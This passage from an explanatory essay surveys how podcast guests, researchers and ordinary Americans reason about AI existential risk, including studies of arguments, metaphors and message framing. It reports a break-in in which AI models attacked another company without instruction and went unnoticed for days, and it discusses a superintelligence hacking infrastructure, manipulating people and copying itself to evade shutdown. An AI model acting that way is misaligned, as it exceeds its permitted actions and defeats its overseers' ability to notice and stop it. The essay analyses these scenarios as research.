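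The study also grouped the arguments by mechanism. The most common pessimistic one was the goal-pursuer, a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. It appeared in 14 arguments from 12 guests. Four guests described a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster. On the optimistic side, eight guests said that AI is a tool without a will of its own and that the danger is human misuse. Five argued that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals, the same argument the biologist had made to Hawking on Reddit in 2015.

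Among these guests, the idea of an AI that causes harm by pursuing a goal was about three times as common as the idea of a machine that rebels. The list of mechanisms doesn't separate interviews from before and after ChatGPT, although later episodes were slightly more likely to contain pessimistic conclusions about AI in general.

### Three popular arguments against the risk

Lay readers are more likely to encounter the optimistic case in a newspaper or blog than in a three-hour interview. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs and assesses three arguments from such sources. The researchers were not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

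The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. People who make the strongest form of this argument say that such talk attracts investment by making AI look immensely powerful, and that it gives technology executives a leading role in debates about regulation. They also say it directs lawmakers towards systems that don't exist yet while biased or intrusive ones remain in use.

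Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of these effects is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor had signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concluded that the distraction argument lacks evidence, though they accepted that some trade-offs exist.

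The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support this conclusion for the public, since reading about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. The evidence about lawmakers is weaker, because we can't tell from one governor's decisions which laws politicians would have passed without warnings about extinction.

The second argument is that AI can become catastrophic only through human frailty, if people design it carelessly, give it the wrong instructions, release it recklessly or use it maliciously. On this view, society already has good reasons to prevent such behaviour, and doing so would also remove the existential danger, so there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers. In this argument, misuse, owners' haste and AI that follows instructions too literally are all human failings.

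Swoboda and colleagues replied that the argument depends on how broadly one defines frailty. If frailty includes every human decision that leads to a disaster, the claim that it causes disasters is trivially true and gives no guidance. If it means only obvious carelessness or malice, there may be exceptions, such as when researchers each act sensibly but their discoveries are dangerous in combination. Finding out which human weaknesses matter most may also require studying takeovers.

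The third argument is that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it could destroy humanity. They could decide not to build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". They could also decide not to connect it to weapons, and they could still switch it off. It would depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

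Swoboda and colleagues considered the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives nearly worthless, because such a system could hack into infrastructure, manipulate people and copy itself. They saw more promise in deciding not to build one, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

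Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at almost everything. Such a system would outwit its operators by definition, but weaker systems might not. The Hugging Face break-in falls in between. OpenAI's models were not superintelligent and the break-in did not end in catastrophe, but the company took several days to notice what they had done. Noticing a problem and switching the system off are separate steps, and the company failed at the first during those days.

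### What Americans compare AI to

These arguments come from people who write or speak in public. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked ordinary Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with a metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and kept 11,790 answers. Software grouped similar metaphors, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20. The largest were:

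| Metaphor | Share | Over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |

Comparisons of AI to teachers, friends and gods also became more common. A few people mentioned the Terminator, which the researchers counted under robots. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

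To measure how human AI seemed, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that predicts missing words. It estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of AI:

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A metaphor counts as human-like if "he" and "she" together have a higher probability than "it", for example 0.6 compared with 0.2. "AI is a teacher" meets this condition. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period.

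The researchers scored warmth and competence by comparing each metaphor with lists of words associated with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a small shift in score can look large. On the scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would be a 40% increase. Some of the warmth scores were also wrong. "Shoddy thief" was scored as warm, and a comparison of AI to "a forever friend" was scored as cold.

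The rise in descriptions of AI as a friend or teacher is easier to trust, because it doesn't depend on the warmth score. It also fits the increase in posts about attachment on r/ChatGPT after May 2024. But the survey began months after ChatGPT's launch, so it can't show whether people saw AI as less human before the launch.

The metaphors are also weak evidence of how people think AI goes wrong, because the question was how AI works, not how it could cause harm. For example, the people who chose a genie (4%) mostly wrote about its seemingly magical abilities rather than the classic story in which a genie grants a wish literally and its master regrets the wording.

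### Do concrete harms move people more?

A friendly image of AI could make warnings about extinction harder to believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings fail for other reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. To get the public to demand AI regulation, the paper recommends talking about jobs and children rather than extinction.

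In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI risks, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

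Because this method forces people to choose between messages, it ranks the messages well but doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone frightened of extinction could still find a message about their job more compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, so one very weak message can pull down a theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did very badly. People can also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

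Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction went viral. Recchia had already found that "existential alarm" was the most upvoted theme among New York Times readers after the Hugging Face break-in. Both are hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' strongest claim, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction.

The rest of their theory holds up better, and even helps explain the reaction. To explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence the public, they argued that people could imagine the danger because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. The break-in may have had a similar effect, on a much smaller scale, by giving people a real case of AI systems escaping control.

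Views and upvotes also measure attention, while Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in petitions and letters to politicians. Coxon's audience doesn't show that extinction would now be a stronger reason to act than jobs. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether it is.

### The six failure models before and after ChatGPT

The table below shows which of the six failure models have been recorded in each community covered so far. The first mark in each cell covers the years before ChatGPT's launch, and the second covers the years after. A tick means a study or a quoted comment records the model, even if the writer was rejecting it. A comment that only names a film doesn't count. A dash means nobody measured it.

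| Community | Rebel machine | Literal servant | Goal-pursuer | Faulty tool | Misuse | Owners' greed or haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter/X | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | ✓ / – | ✓ / ✓ |
| Reddit | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / – | ✓ / – | ✓ / ✓ | – / ✓ | – / ✓ |
| YouTube | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Physics Forums and Tildes | – / – | – / – | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / – |
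| LessWrong | – / – | – / – | ✓ / ✓ | – / – | ✓ / ✓ | – / – |
| Hacker News | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| New York Times comments | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / ✓ | – / ✓ | – / ✓ |

No cell is marked absent, because no study looked for one of these models in a community and failed to find it. Some ticks have weak support. The early tick for the goal-pursuer model on Reddit is based on Hawking's own answers, and the early tick for the owners model on Twitter is based on general distrust of the army and Google. YouTube has no ticks because commenters used words such as "Skynet" and "kill", but no reasons were recorded.

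Every explanation recorded after ChatGPT's launch also appears somewhere before it, so there is no sign that the launch introduced any of them. It may have changed how often people used them, but only 8 of the 42 cells have ticks for both periods, and even those don't show whether an explanation became more common. The closest thing to a new explanation is the agreeable chatbot that slowly harms its user, which fits none of the six.

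### "It's only a tool"

People who say that AI is only a tool often think they understand it better than those who expect it to become conscious. They have a point about consciousness. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most participants in recent surveys said ChatGPT was conscious, while experts generally think that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive.

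Other results make the public look more sceptical. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated many AI systems' capacity for experience about as low as a rock's. The highest-rated system, a robot dog, scored far below an ant. Participants rated AI higher on agency, the capacity to plan and act, but those ratings were still usually low or moderate. The results may differ from the ChatGPT surveys because of how the questions were asked. Someone who thinks a chatbot feels very slightly more than a rock could be counted as believing it is conscious.

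"It's only a tool" can mean that AI has no feelings, or that it does only what people tell it to do. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence against it, since nobody had told the models to attack another company. Toner (2026), who once served on OpenAI's board, called the break-in the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed.

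As in Hawking's Reddit session, people who expect AI to wake up and people who call it a tool often both assume that only a machine with feelings could turn on its makers. This assumption rules out a machine that has no feelings but turns on them in pursuit of a goal. People who expect an awakening are at least prepared for a loss of control, while those who call AI a tool are better prepared for wrong answers and fraud, which most users are far more likely to encounter.

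People who call AI a tool don't necessarily think it is safe. *Why They Disagree* includes AI researcher Sergey Levine's view that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The study counted this view as optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about safety and reliability. Comments that AI "isn't an agent" probably include both attitudes too.

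A survey could ask separately whether AI can feel anything and whether it could do something harmful that nobody had asked for. The 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues came close to doing this, and its results suggest that some lay people already distinguished the two beliefs before ChatGPT.

### Blaming the owners

A reader who writes that greed will destroy humanity explains why a company would build or release something dangerous, but often not what the system would then do. The argument also needs a theory of how the system fails. One full version is that companies racing for profit skip tests, that untested systems sometimes pursue goals nobody intended, and that a capable system with such a goal could do great damage.

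Commenters who mention only greed may have no theory of how the machine itself goes wrong, or may consider it too obvious to state. Even in the long podcast interviews, guests left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A two-sentence comment has much less room, so not mentioning the machine is poor evidence that a commenter blames greed instead.

Some people do blame greed instead of AI. A New York Times reader wrote in 2023 that capitalism, not AI, would destroy humanity. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one AI expert similarly contrasted "evil AI destroying humanity" with "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and called the corporations the more pressing risk. Seven podcast guests feared that a few companies or states would use AI to control everyone else, with the AI working exactly as its owners wanted.

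Coxon, by contrast, blamed companies for racing to build systems that he thought could kill everyone. His argument about greed depends on a theory of machine failure, since in his view the race matters only because the systems are dangerous.

Studies that allow only one answer, as Recchia's did, can't record this combination. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which surveyed AI models rather than people, asked for the primary cause of a catastrophe. The options included "rogue AI" and "AI race", and the second covered companies that put profits before safety. Both would apply if a company released a rogue system because a rival was about to do the same.

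The break-in could also be explained in several ways. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was excited by how much the models had done autonomously, even though his company was the victim. People worried about existential risk thought the same autonomy confirmed their fears. Someone who blames OpenAI's carelessness can agree with both views about what the models did.

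Researchers would learn more by asking commenters whether AI would still be dangerous if a careful, honest organisation built it than by counting mentions of greed. People who blame only greed should say no, and people who also expect the machine itself to fail should say yes. New owners or stricter laws might satisfy the first group, while the second would also want better ways to control the machine.

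People can also be angry at companies without knowing which decisions cause the harm. Li and colleagues gave half of their participants only the beginning of a story about a chatbot and asked what could go wrong. The other half also read about the failure and judged how likely it was. Many participants wanted companies and governments, and often users and the public, to deal with the risks. Yet they often overlooked decisions about collecting data and releasing products, which are where greed and haste would cause harm.
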